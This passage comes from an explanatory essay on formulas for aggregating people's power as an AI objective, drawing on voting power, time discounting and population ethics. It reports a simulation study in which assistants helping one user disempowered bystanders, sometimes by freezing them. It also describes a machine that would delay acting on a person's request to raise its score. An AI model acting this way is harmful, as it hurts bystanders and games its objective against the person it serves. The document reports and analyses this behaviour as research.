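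Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, proved that this difficulty affects a wide range of rules. They assume that copying the whole population several times never changes which of two situations is better. Under this assumption, a rule that never lets tiny gains to the well-off justify a much larger loss to the worst-off person must give that person full priority, even when a tiny gain for them means large losses for any number of others.

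Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, gives a proof that shows how the two demands collide. Suppose a village with one poor person and many rich ones accepts both of these principles:

- The poor person may lose 1 unit if everyone else gains 2.
- A poor person's gain of 10 justifies a loss of 0.1 for any number of rich people.

In a thousand copies of the village, the first principle implies that things get no worse if every poor person loses 1 and every rich person gains 2. The second implies that they still get no worse if one poor person then gains 10 and every rich person loses 0.1. By the Pigou–Dalton principle, sharing that 10 equally among all thousand poor people, 0.01 each, doesn't make things worse either. After thirty rounds of these last two steps, each poor person has regained 0.3 and each rich person has lost 3. The poor are now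 0.7 below where they started and the rich are 1 below, so everyone is worse off, even though the principles imply that no step made things worse.

Copying the population doesn't change how P ranks situations, so the dilemma still applies to the formula. At any fixed ξ, tiny gains to enough other people will outweigh Ben's loss. Raising ξ increases the number of people needed, but it also brings the formula closer to strict priority.

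One way out is to drop the condition about copying. Fleurbaey and Tungodden propose a rule that weights people by their rank from the bottom, with each weight a fixed fraction of the one before. If the fraction is 1/2, the worst-off person has more weight than everyone else together, and a thousand gains of 0.0015 bits can't outweigh Ben's last bit. But the person ranked 31st from the bottom has only about a billionth of the worst-off person's weight, so nearly everyone in a large society becomes irrelevant. Sakamoto criticises such rules for neglecting the interests of the whole. He shows that a rule can protect the poorest person and still let large gains to others prevail, provided the gains reach a large enough share of the population. This threshold can't be a fixed number of people, however large.

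### Can everyone's power grow at once?

Roads, vaccines and literacy can give everyone more power at the same time. But power over other people is partly rivalrous. For example, if Ada alone decides whether to dam the river, Ben doesn't decide. Heitzig and Potham leave the question of how people influence one another's power to future research.

Even when people compete over a single decision, their total power can depend on the voting rule. Lionel Penrose in 1946 and John Banzhaf in 1965 independently proposed measuring a voter's power as the probability that their vote decides the result, if everyone else is equally likely to vote yes or no. With 101 voters and majority rule, a vote is decisive when the other 100 split evenly. The probability of this is about 0.08, so the total over all voters is about 8. Under a dictatorship the total is 1, because the dictator always decides the result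 and the other 100 people never do. Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1979 that no voting rule has a higher total than majority rule.

The total can exceed 1 because several people can be decisive at once. About 16% of votes end 51 to 50, and in each of these, any of the 51 people on the winning side could have changed the result by voting the other way. They could all have changed the same result, so the 8 doesn't represent eight separate decisions. The total also depends heavily on assuming that opinion is evenly divided. If each voter has a 60% chance of voting yes, it falls from 8 to about 1.04, barely more than the 1 under a dictatorship.

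Heitzig and Potham's formula scores the same vote lower than always rejecting the proposal, a stranger result that they don't discuss. Suppose the only two goals are that the proposal passes and that it fails, with ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and no delay. Under majority rule each voter gets the result they want 54% of the time, so each has log2(2 × 0.54²), or about −0.78 bits. Under a dictatorship the dictator has 1 bit and everyone else has −1. P is slightly higher for majority rule (−7.44) than for the dictatorship (−7.65). But if the council abolishes the vote and always rejects the proposal, everyone has 0 bits and P rises to −6.66.

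The reason is that ζ = 2 penalises the uncertainty of the vote more than it rewards a voter's small influence. Abolishing the vote scores higher with as few as five voters. With 101 voters, majority rule would score higher only if ζ were below about 1.12. Aversion to inequality doesn't change the ranking, because voting and abolition both treat everyone equally.

Heitzig and Potham mention the alternative of measuring the power of groups as well as individuals, which might help. All 101 voters together can guarantee either result, so as a group they have 1 bit of power, which they lose if the council abolishes the vote. Someone would still have to decide which groups count and how much.

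### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that increases one person's power can unintentionally reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using a set of simulated five-by-five-cell rooms called Disempower-Grid. Each room contains a user, a bystander and an AI assistant, with walls and boxes that block the way. The user and the bystander each head for a goal, and a new one appears whenever they reach it.

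Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to help only the user. One version maximised the user's empowerment, measured as the information that the user's next move carries about where they will be three steps later. The other version inferred the user's goal and helped them reach it. The researchers then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander was worse off, with 100 generated rooms for each set of abilities.

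| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box in the room | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The lowest and highest rates, 27% and 96%, come from assistants with the same abilities but different objectives. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant inferring the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and so froze the bystander. The other assistant had less reason to do this because its calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

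Bystanders also lost power in ways other than freezing. In some rooms the assistant stood on the bystander's goal, or narrowed a passage with boxes and stayed in it. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant left it there because moving it would not have helped the user.

The rates near 50% are hard to interpret. The researchers counted any decrease, however small, so an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander could produce a rate of about half. The room generator also placed boxes next to the user and kept them off the bystander's path, which probably left the bystander with more to lose than to gain. The rate of 96% is too high for chance to explain, but it depends on the assistant being able to freeze people, which few real assistants can do.

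In a further experiment, the researchers trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, weighted equally. They used a separate set of 110 rooms, in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these rooms. Maximising the sum instead increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 rooms and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, while the user reached fewer.

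A plain sum was thus enough to reduce the harm, though it left the person the assistant was supposed to serve worse off. Yang and colleagues did not test a rule such as P, which gives extra weight to whoever has less power. They point out that using the sum is difficult in practice because the assistant needs to know what actions are available to every bystander, and any rule like P would have the same problem. Anyone missing from the assistant's model gets no weight, whatever the value of ξ.

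## How should power be combined over time and under uncertainty?

The score P covers the people alive at one moment, but selling the river affects many moments, and nobody knows in advance how wet they will be. The last two stages of Heitzig and Potham's measure therefore combine the moments of one possible history into a score T, and the possible histories into a score L:

T = −log2 Σ γ^(u−t) 2^(−ηP)

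L = −log2 E[2^(−ρT)]

The sum in T runs over every period u from the present period, t, onward, and P is the aggregate power in period u. E is the average over possible histories, weighted by their probabilities, and γ is the discount factor. The parameter η (eta) expresses aversion to inequality between periods, and ρ (rho) expresses aversion to uncertainty. Both are above 0.

The condition about delay applies to T and L, as it does to P, and again leaves three kinds of formula at each stage. Heitzig and Potham chose the kind that gives an AI system a reason to even out power over time and to reduce uncertainty.

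Another of their conditions is that adding a final period in which everyone is all-powerful leaves the score, T, unchanged. Adding any other period then lowers T. With η = 1 and no discounting, ten periods with a P of 5 give a T of 1.68, while the first five alone give 2.68. T can sensibly rank histories of equal length, but if an action can end the history, ending it early may raise T.

### What the three parameters do

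Suppose a steady plan keeps P at 2 for two periods, while another plan makes P 4 in the first period and 0 in the second. With η = 1 and no discounting, T is 1 for the steady plan and −0.09 for the other. A larger η widens the gap.

Discounting favors the other plan over the steady one, because the other plan's bad period comes second. The steady plan scores lower than the other plan if γ is below 0.25 when η = 1, or below about 0.06 when η = 2.

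Discounting treats people in later periods as if they had more power than they do, and over longer stretches even mild discounting has a large effect. With η = 1 and γ = 0.99, a period 100 steps away counts as if its P were 1.45 bits higher than it is. With γ = 0.9, it counts as if P were 15 bits higher. People disagree about whether anything justifies a γ below 1.

The value of η also determines whether inequality over time or inequality between people counts more. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham compare two histories. In one, Ada has 1 bit and then 2, while Ben has 2 and then 1. In the other, both have 1 bit and then both have 2. They think the first is better because power is spread more evenly over time. With ξ = 1, the formula ranks the first higher only if η is above 1, and they used 1.1 in their simulation. The histories tie when η is 1, and the second ranks higher when η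 is below 1. The 2026 version allows values below 1 because it requires only that η be above 0.

As for ρ, suppose one plan makes T equal to 2 for certain, and another makes it 1 or 4 with equal probability. The second plan has the higher average, 2.5, but L ranks it first only if ρ is below about 0.69.

### Why ρ = 1 is convenient

When ρ = 1, L depends on the average of a sum, which equals the sum of the averages. A computer can therefore start with the last period and work backwards. It gives each state s of the world a value V, where a lower V is better:

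V(s) = 2^(−ηP(s)) + γ × the average V of the states that may come next

L is then −log2 V. No other value of ρ allows this.

An example with ρ = 2, η = 1 and no discounting shows why. Suppose people can choose between two plans for the second of two periods. The safe plan gives a P of 1. The risky plan gives a P of 0 with probability 1/3 and 4 with probability 2/3. If P was 4 in the first period, the safe plan gives the better score for the whole history, but if P was 0, the risky plan does. The computer therefore has to take the first period into account when it values the second.

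A plan that is best at the outset can also stop being best later. If P is 0 in the first period, the best plan at the outset is to take the risk in the second. But L counts only what is still to come, so once the second period arrives, the safe plan scores higher. With ρ = 1, the risky plan is better in every case, so the ranking doesn't change.

These are good reasons to set ρ = 1 in a computer program, but they aren't moral reasons. Setting ρ = 1 also makes η determine aversion to risk as well as to inequality over time, because when only one period remains, L is −log2 of the average of 2^(−ηP).

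### Counting the same choice many times

People enjoy welfare in a particular period, so a total over time counts a good meal once. But power in a period is an ability to attain things later, so a single option can raise the score of every period in which it stays open.

Suppose the only two goals on Ada's list are becoming a miller and becoming a smith, and her choice between them is final. She has 1 bit until she chooses and 0 bits afterwards. Over ten periods, a plain sum gives her 1 bit if she chooses after the first period and 10 if she never chooses. T is also higher if she never chooses. With ξ = η = 1 and no discounting, it is −2.32 if she never chooses and −3.25 if she chooses after the first period.

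Some of this repetition is reasonable, because while the choice is open, Ada can change her mind and may learn more about milling. But the score is the same even if she has known since childhood that she wants to be a smith.

The effect becomes more worrying when somebody else controls the delay. Suppose a machine will arrange whichever apprenticeship Ada asks for, and must commit in advance to how long she waits. Let γ_h be 0.99 and ζ be 2, so that each period of waiting lowers her power at the start by about 0.03 bits. If the machine maximises only her present power, it should act in the next period. If it maximises T over 100 periods without discounting, it should make her wait 34 periods. Each extra period of waiting replaces one in which she would have had 0 bits, which raises T until her power at the start would fall below 0.

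Heitzig and Potham describe a similar effect when a machine asks people to confirm irreversible orders. Delay lets the person keep the power to decide for longer, but the machine eventually obeys, because otherwise the person could never attain the goal. In the 2025 version, they add that the machine asks for confirmation more often when its objective includes later power. This reasoning holds only if the periods after the decision count. In their example, however, the game ends when the machine obeys. If Ada's history ended there too, waiting would only add periods to the sum, and the machine should act at once.

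Scoring only the present would avoid the repetition, since Ada's power now already reflects what she can attain later. But it would leave out everyone not yet born. Counting each person once, say when they reach adulthood, would include future people but miss whatever happened to anyone after they were counted.

### Taking turns or keeping one's place

Combining people first and periods second hides whether the same people have more power in every period. Suppose Ada has 2 bits and Ben has 1 in the first of two periods. In the second, they either keep those amounts or swap them. Any anonymous score for a single period is the same in all these cases, so T can't distinguish a permanent ranking from a rotating one.

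In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham give an alternative that combines each person's periods first:

L_h = −log2 E[(Σ γ^(u−t) 2^(−ηI))^ρ]

L′ = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξL_h)

The first formula gives one person's lifetime power, and the second combines lifetime power across people. The table compares the two orders with ξ = 2, η = ρ = 1 and no discounting. Only scores in the same row are comparable.

| What is combined first | Permanent ranking | Rotating ranking |
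|---|---|---|
| Everyone in each period (T) | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Each person's life (L′) | −0.32 | −0.17 |

In the second row, each person's sum under rotation is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. Under the permanent ranking, Ada's sum is 1/2 and Ben's is 1. Squaring these sums (because ξ = 2) and adding the squares gives 1.125 for rotation and 1.25 for the permanent ranking. Rotation scores higher because a smaller total gives a higher score.

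Even if we combine each person's power over their lifetime before combining across people, rotation scores higher than a permanent ranking only when ξ is above 1. The two tie at ξ = 1, the value Heitzig and Potham chose in 2025, and the permanent ranking scores higher below 1.

Fixing everyone's power at 1 or 2 bits also exaggerates the contrast, because a person's present power depends partly on what they will be able to do later. If Ben knows that his turn is coming, he can already attain some of the goals it will bring. Suppose the person on top has four goals within reach in each period and the other has two, and that in the first period each second-period goal adds 0.81 to the sum inside I instead of 1. Ben's first-period sum is then 3.62 if he will stay at the bottom and 5.24 if he will rise. T becomes 1.29 for permanence and 1.39 for rotation, so even the period-first order now favours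 taking turns. But this effect is limited to changes within a lifetime. If Ben's family stays at the bottom for one generation and Ada's for the next, a rise after Ben's death adds little to his power.

Besides giving a figure for each generation, combining people first lets Heitzig and Potham treat −2^(−ηP) as a reward, so they can use standard reinforcement learning methods. It also allows a safety rule under which an assistant with some other task may take an action only if the expected future is at least as good as keeping P at its present level forever. These advantages do not show that a permanent underclass is as good as taking turns.

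### Harsanyi's theorem

The next choice is whether to judge each person's prospects or the final outcomes. John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for adding up people's prospects in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit him with the first compelling case for the summing part of utilitarianism, which Mill, Sidgwick and Hare took for granted.

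Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, state his assumptions simply:

- Each person ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible results, weighted by probability.
- Society also ranks gambles by expected utility.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society.

It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. If society must also prefer whatever is better for some people and worse for nobody, the weights can all be positive.

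A coin toss shows how the assumptions work together. Suppose heads gives Ada a utility of 10 and Ben 0, and tails does the reverse. Each has an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and a certain 5 each, and society must be indifferent too. Society values the toss at the average of its two results, and if it treats Ada and Ben alike, those results are equally good. So 5 each is exactly as good as 10 for one and 0 for the other, which means society can't be averse to inequality in utility.

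A sum of utilities can still be averse to inequality in bits. If Ada and Ben are cautious, each may prefer 1 bit for certain to an even chance of 0 or 3 bits. A utility of −2^(−I) gives this preference, and the sum of their utilities is then higher when each has 1 bit than when one has 3 and the other has none. When η = ρ = 1, L ranks futures by this kind of sum, with −2^(−ξI) as each person's utility in each period. Someone who accepts Harsanyi's argument could therefore accept L at those values, as long as ξ also describes how cautious people should be about their own power.

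According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Sen and others denied that the result supports utilitarianism, for technical reasons to do with the theory of expected utility. In that theory, a person's utilities represent how they rank gambles. The theorem does not show that a unit of such utility is a unit of welfare.

### Diamond's lottery

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to Harsanyi's second assumption. As Epstein and Segal describe his example, a government can give an indivisible good to the first of two identical people or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If it makes no difference who gets the good, expected utility implies that the two policies are equally good. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both people a fair chance.

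A common reply is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that losing a fair toss counts as a different outcome from being passed over. If being passed over is worse for the loser, society can prefer the toss while still maximizing expected utility. This reply is more useful for welfare than for power, because Ben can attain the same goals whether he loses a toss or is passed over.

Epstein and Segal instead drop the assumption that society maximises expected utility. If society is indifferent between two results but individuals disagree about them, they require an even toss between the results to be strictly better than either one. They also require that swapping the probabilities in a lottery between the two results make no difference. Given the remaining assumptions, society's score must then be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. One such function is U₁ + U₂ + U₁U₂, which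 gives 1 if the first person receives the good for certain, 1.22 if a lottery favours one person by two to one, and 1.25 for an even toss.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that giving moral value to artificial lotteries would lead to highly counterintuitive policies. Epstein and Segal call his arguments cogent but defend the preference for the coin toss.

### Judging prospects or outcomes

Suppose that anyone with a ferry licence has 1 bit and anyone without one has 0. The council can give the only licence to Ada or toss a coin for it. A third policy is to back a scheme that is equally likely to produce two licences or none. The table uses ξ = 2, η = ρ = 1 and a single period after the result is known.

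| Policy | Heads | Tails | L | L′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ada | Ada has it | Ada has it | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Toss for it | Ada has it | Ben has it | −0.32 | −0.17 |
| Two or none | Both have one | Neither has one | −0.32 | −0.17 |

L depends only on final outcomes, so the toss scores the same as giving the licence to Ada. Changing ρ raises or lowers the third policy's score but doesn't break this tie. L′ takes the average within each life, so it depends on people's prospects and ranks the toss higher. The scores match those for permanent and rotating rankings because an even chance of a place counts the same in L′ as a turn in it. But L′ also gives the toss the same score as the third policy, even though the toss always ends in inequality and the third policy never does.

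The period before the toss complicates this, because the quantity I includes chances as well as certainties. Suppose one goal needs no licence and another does. While waiting for the toss, each person is sure of the first goal and has a one-half chance of the second. With ζ = 2, P is −0.36 in that period, compared with −0.32 if Ada already has the licence. With ζ = 1.5, P is −0.13 in that period, which is higher than if Ada already has the licence. The preference for reliability can thus cancel the value of a fair chance. There is some reason to penalise the wait, since people typically have to make life plans before they know the result, as Epstein and Segal point out about military draft lotteries.

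Economists call judging prospects "ex ante" and judging outcomes "ex post". Mongin and Pivato explain that the two approaches to social welfare are compatible when everyone uses the same probabilities, as Harsanyi assumed, but not when people's probabilities differ. Suppose Ada and Ben each have 3 bits and can make a bet on the weather that leaves the winner with 4 bits and the loser with 0. If each is 90% sure of winning, each expects 3.6 bits, so both want to bet. Yet whatever the weather, the total will fall from 6 bits to 4 and the minimum from 3 to 0. Respecting their unanimous wish therefore means accepting an outcome that is certain to be worse by the total, the minimum and P.

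Mongin and Pivato describe three responses: judging only prospects, judging only outcomes, or compromising between the two. Heitzig and Potham avoid this conflict because their AI system calculates every probability from its own model of the world. Ada's and Ben's beliefs about the weather affect their scores only by changing what the model predicts they will do.

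## Total or average when the number of people can change?

Ada and Ben have so far been the valley's only residents, whatever the council decided. But irrigation can attract families, and a run of dry years can lead a couple to have one child instead of three. Greaves's *Population axiology* gives larger examples, such as dividing life-saving resources between the young and the old, or deciding how much to do about climate change, which could reduce the number of people the Earth can support. To compare the results of such choices, we need a population axiology, which is a ranking of outcomes that may contain different numbers of people. Each outcome covers all of history, so it includes everyone who has already died.

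Populations can be ranked by total welfare or by average welfare. Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's lifetime welfare and add the results. When the number of people is fixed, this gives the same ranking as the total. Sakamoto (2025), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, used the populations below to show how the total and the average can rank populations differently. A life at 0 is on the border of being worth living, a life at 1 is bare survival in poverty, and a life at 10 is decent. The last column assumes a critical level of 2.

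| Population | Total | Average | Total above critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 10 | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| 101 people at 1 | 101 | 1 | −101 |
| 10 people at 10 and 100 at 1 | 200 | 1.8 | −20 |
| 10 people at 10 and one at −1 | 99 | 9 | 77 |

### The total view

On the total view, adding a life worth living makes the world better if nobody else is made worse off. The total view is also separable, which means the value of adding that life doesn't depend on how many other people there are or how happy they are.

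The first two rows of the table show the main objection to using the total, which is higher with 101 people barely surviving than with ten people living decently. Derek Parfit called the general problem the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If we judge by the total, then however good the lives of ten billion people are, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), Arrhenius suggests, following Parfit, that the ecstasies of such a life might only just outweigh its agonies, or that it might contain nothing better than assembly-line work, potatoes and piped music.

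### The average view

The average view avoids this result in Parfit's original case and fits the thought that how well people live matters more than how many people live. Someone who had to live as a random member of one of two populations would choose the one with the higher average. But this thought experiment assumes that the chooser will exist either way, so we may not learn much from it about whether creating people is good.

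The last two rows of the table show a worse problem. Adding 100 people whose lives are worth living lowers the average from 10 to 1.8, while adding one person whose life is worse than nothing lowers it only to 9. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the miserable person. Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion. The average can even rise when every new life is miserable. If ten people are at −10, adding ten more at −9 raises the average to −9.5. Parfit made the same point with an imaginary hell whose tyrants promise to torture any new children slightly less than everyone else.

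Averages also make past lives relevant to present choices. Suppose 100 people have ever lived, and a couple could have a child with a welfare of 5. The child would raise the average if the other people averaged 4, and lower it if they averaged 6. So the couple would need to know how happy people were in ancient Egypt. Parfit objected that Egyptology can't be relevant to whether we should have children.

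Past lives can also bring back the repugnant conclusion. Budolfson and the economist Dean Spears showed that the average view escapes it only when the choice affects everyone in the population. Suppose 100 people have already lived, with an average welfare of 0. Adding one person at 90 brings the average to 0.89, but adding 1,000 people at 1 brings it to 0.91. This example depends on past welfare being low. If past lives averaged more than 1, adding people at 1 would lower the average.

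### Critical levels and compromises

Critical-level views are also separable, but on these views adding a life is an improvement only if that life is better than barely worth living, which blocks the repugnant conclusion. In the table, the 101 people at 1 score −101.

With a critical level of 2, a similar conclusion remains, because 801 people at 2.1 outrank ten people at 10, by 80.1 to 80. Parfit (2016) described this as a weaker form of the repugnant conclusion. This weaker conclusion seems acceptable if a life at the critical level is already quite good. But raising the critical level makes the sadistic conclusion worse, because more lives that are worth living count as losses. Even at a critical level of 2, a world of 121 people at 1 scores −121, which is lower than the −120 for ten people in agony at −10. Greaves presents this trade-off as a dilemma for anyone choosing a critical level.

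Variable-value views, another compromise, work like the total view in small populations and the average view in large ones. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that rises ever more slowly towards a limit. Arrhenius shows that this still leads to the sadistic conclusion. He starts with one person at welfare 100 and lets each further person add 0.9 times as much to the function as the one before. Adding one person at −1 then gives a higher score (about 94) than adding two people at 1 (about 92).

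Views that change from total to average must also specify where the change happens. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, examined two leading views of this kind. They assumed realistic figures for how many people have lived and will live, and added a very weak requirement that the views approve of adding people in some cases. Under these conditions, both views were nearly the same as the total view and had implications that would repel anyone who rejects the total view because of the repugnant conclusion.

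### Person-affecting views

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Person-affecting views develop this idea. On these views, if Ada decides not to have a daughter, no one misses out on anything, whereas making an existing child less happy harms someone. Many people also doubt that a possible child's happiness gives anyone a moral reason to have that child.

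This neutrality is hard to turn into a ranking. It can't mean that a world with an extra person is exactly as good as the same world without her. If it did, adding her at welfare level 5 and adding her at level 100 would both be exactly as good as not adding her, so the two additions would be equally good, which is plainly false. Greaves credits this argument to Broome.

One alternative is to count only the people who will exist whatever we choose. Suppose Ada can stay childless, have a daughter with welfare 1 and keep her own welfare at 10, or have a daughter with welfare 90 and fall to 9 herself. Because Ada could stay childless, the daughter doesn't count, so the second option ranks above the third. If Ada couldn't stay childless, the daughter would count and the third option would rank above the second.

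Another version minimises harm, measured by how far each existing person falls short of the best life they could have had. It avoids the mistake about the two daughters, but if the daughter could have had a welfare of 90, it counts having her with a welfare of 80 as worse than not having her at all. It also faces the non-identity problem, which arises when a policy changes which people are born.

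Others say that outcomes with different populations are incomparable. They therefore can't say that adding one person would make things worse, even if it turned everyone else's life from bliss into hell. Neutrality is most plausible for a single child whose birth affects nobody else, and it helps much less with choices that shape whole future populations.

### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

Arrhenius proved that no complete and consistent ranking of populations by welfare can meet all six of these conditions:

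- Dominance: if two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- Addition: if adding some people who are worse off than the existing population is bad, then adding more people who are worse off still is at least as bad.
- Minimal non-extreme priority: for some number q, adding q people with excellent lives and one person with a slightly bad life is at least as good as adding q + 1 people with lives barely worth living.
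- No repugnant conclusion: some equal population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living.
- No sadistic conclusion: adding people with bad lives is never better than adding people with lives worth living.
- No anti-egalitarian conclusion: an equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average.

The proof uses five populations that form a circle. Let A be a group with excellent lives that meets the fourth condition, and let 1, 2, 3 and 4 be levels at which life is barely worth living. The crowds are large enough to bring the averages close to their level.

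| Population | Why it is at least as good as the one below |
|---|---|
| Everyone at 2 | It is equal and has a higher average |
| A, q more excellent lives and a crowd at 1 | The added crowd has lives worth living, unlike the person at −1 |
| A, q more excellent lives and one person at −1 | Minimal non-extreme priority |
| A and q + 1 people at 4 | The addition condition, as explained below |
| A and a crowd at 3 | |

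The argument that the fourth population is no worse than the fifth has more steps. A population the same size as the fifth, with everyone at 4, is at least as good as the fifth, because everyone in it is equally well off and its average is higher. A alone is at least as good as that equal population, because lives at 4 are barely worth living. So A alone is also at least as good as the fifth population. If the fourth were worse than the fifth, it would therefore be worse than A alone, and adding the q + 1 people at 4 would be bad. By the addition condition, adding the larger crowd at 3 would be at least as bad, which contradicts the assumption that the fourth is worse than the fifth.

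The first and last populations are the same size. Everybody has 2 in the first and at least 3 in the last, so the last is better by dominance. But the other steps imply that the first is at least as good as the last, so no ranking can satisfy all six conditions.

Each familiar view has a problem. The total view leads to the repugnant conclusion, and the average and critical-level views lead to the sadistic conclusion. Giving strict priority to whoever is worst off violates the principle of minimal non-extreme priority, because no number of excellent lives could make up for one slightly bad life.

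### Which condition to give up

Simon Knutsson rejects one of the theorem's conditions, minimal non-extreme priority. He thinks it would be immoral to accept someone's suffering so that people who are already happy become happier, so he doesn't regard the theorem as a problem for his view. His position is hard to accept if the suffering is as slight as the theorem allows.

The theorem also assumes that any two populations can be compared. Arrhenius admits that the proof fails without this assumption but sees little reason to drop it. If we can compare people's welfare, it's unclear why a population with excellent lives and one with barely good lives should be incomparable.

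Sakamoto found a formula that avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions while satisfying anonymity and the Pigou–Dalton principle. It adds a number that rises with total welfare but has an upper limit to the geometric mean of everyone's welfare, which is set to 0 if anyone is at or below 0. A population of barely good lives can't score far above the limit, however large it is, so a small population with good enough lives ranks higher. But adding a single person at 0 to a flourishing population reduces the geometric mean to 0, and in some cases no improvement in everyone else's life, however large, can make up for it. Sakamoto proves that if some improvement is required to be enough, no formula can meet all these requirements along with a few other mild conditions.

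Two proposals from 2026 limit how much value large numbers of people can add. *Eigenism* values people partly by how distinctively they are connected to a community. If M barely happy strangers join N existing people, their combined contribution grows with M/(N + M), which never exceeds 1. In Forethought's *The Saturation View*, William MacAskill presents a view he developed with Christian Tarsney that treats the possible kinds of experience as regions of a map. As Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* explains, the first lives in a region add a lot of value, and further lives of the same kind add less and less, up to a ceiling.

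The ceiling stops a vast number of similar drab lives from outweighing a rich and varied world. But it also makes a new life worth less if enough similar lives existed long ago or exist far away. The objection about ancient Egypt therefore applies here too, though only for Egyptians whose experiences were like ours.

### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

The total view satisfies all the other conditions in the theorem, so accepting the repugnant conclusion removes the contradiction. Greaves notes that the same is true of every other impossibility theorem of this kind known when she wrote. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, argued that researchers should stop treating it as disqualifying. The 29 signatories agreed on three points:

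- A view can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion.
- The fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense.
- Other properties of a view matter too and may turn out to be decisive.

They did not endorse the repugnant conclusion or the total view, and they reached their agreement for different reasons. Some think our intuitions about the case are unreliable, because we can't picture huge numbers, are bad at adding up many small benefits, and may imagine a barely good life as a bad one. Others point out that no real choice may ever involve a population as large as the argument needs. Still others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning. They also mention that Parfit himself came to think it was a mistake to reject strong arguments just because their conclusions seem implausible.

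The explanation about huge numbers has limits, because Sakamoto's version needs only 101 people, which isn't hard to picture. However, the gap in welfare between his two groups is also smaller than in Parfit's case. Some readers of *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* (2021), an online announcement of the statement, objected that the statement relied on its signatories' reputations and gave no new arguments. Others replied that the older arguments had received too little attention. The statement is good evidence that experts disagree about whether the repugnant conclusion refutes a view, but it doesn't settle which view to choose.

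### Population size and power

Heitzig and Potham use a fixed set of people, so their score P never has to compare populations of different sizes. In their conclusion they warn that population ethics, and the question of who counts as human, are likely to cause problems when a system operates on a very large scale. They don't specify those problems, but some follow directly from the formula.

Suppose ξ = 1 and everyone has 1 bit. Each person then adds 1/2 to the sum inside P, and a larger sum means a lower score. P is 1 for one person, 0 for two, −0.58 for three and −1 for four. Only an all-powerful person would add nothing to the sum, so adding anyone with finite power lowers P, and the critical level is in effect infinite. The philosopher Christoph Fehige, whom Arrhenius cites, similarly holds that it is intrinsically wrong to create anyone who will have even one unfulfilled preference.

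Deaths matter as much as births. If Ada and Ben each have 1 bit, P is 0. If Ben dies and the sum then covers only the living, P rises to 1. If he stays in the sum at 0 bits, P falls to −0.58. Using a fixed set of people therefore protects Ben, as long as he stays in the sum after he dies.

Keeping the dead in the sum suggests also including people who might never be born. The table compares the original formula with two modified versions. One counts four possible people throughout, each at 0 bits until they exist. The other adds log2 of the number of people to P, which turns the sum inside the logarithm into an average.

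| People who exist, each with 1 bit | P | P with four possible people | P averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.81 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.58 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.58 | −1.32 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Counting possible people reverses the conclusion, because creating someone with 1 bit changes their entry from 1 to 1/2. Creating anyone with more than 0 bits is then an improvement, just as creating anyone with positive welfare is on the total view.

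This brings back a version of the repugnant conclusion. An existing person can lower the sum by at most 1, however powerful they are, so ten people with unlimited power lower it by 10. A person with 0.1 bits of power lowers it by 0.067, so 150 such people lower it by slightly more than 10 and rank above the ten. With ζ = 2, someone has 0.1 bits of power if they are certain to achieve one goal and have a 27% chance of achieving one other.

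We could also count possible people at some number of bits between zero and infinity, called the critical level. This choice affects which population size is best. Suppose the valley can provide 12 bits of power in total, shared equally among the people who live there. If possible people count at 0 bits, P rises with the number of people, however little power each has. If they count at 2 bits, the best number is three people with 4 bits each, while under the original formula it is zero.

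Averaged P is highest when a single resident has all 12 bits. Averaging also leads to something like the sadistic conclusion. If ten people have 10 bits each, adding one person with no choice at all gives an averaged P of 3.4, which is higher than the 3.1 from adding 100 people who can each choose among eight outcomes. But past lives don't affect this average, because P covers only one moment at a time.

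Choosing the critical level is harder for power than for welfare. Zero welfare is the border between lives worth living and lives that aren't, but zero bits of power isn't, since an infant with almost no power can have a very good life and a powerful adult can be miserable. Setting the level for power would therefore require judging what makes a life good, which the power measure was meant to avoid.

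### Histories that end early

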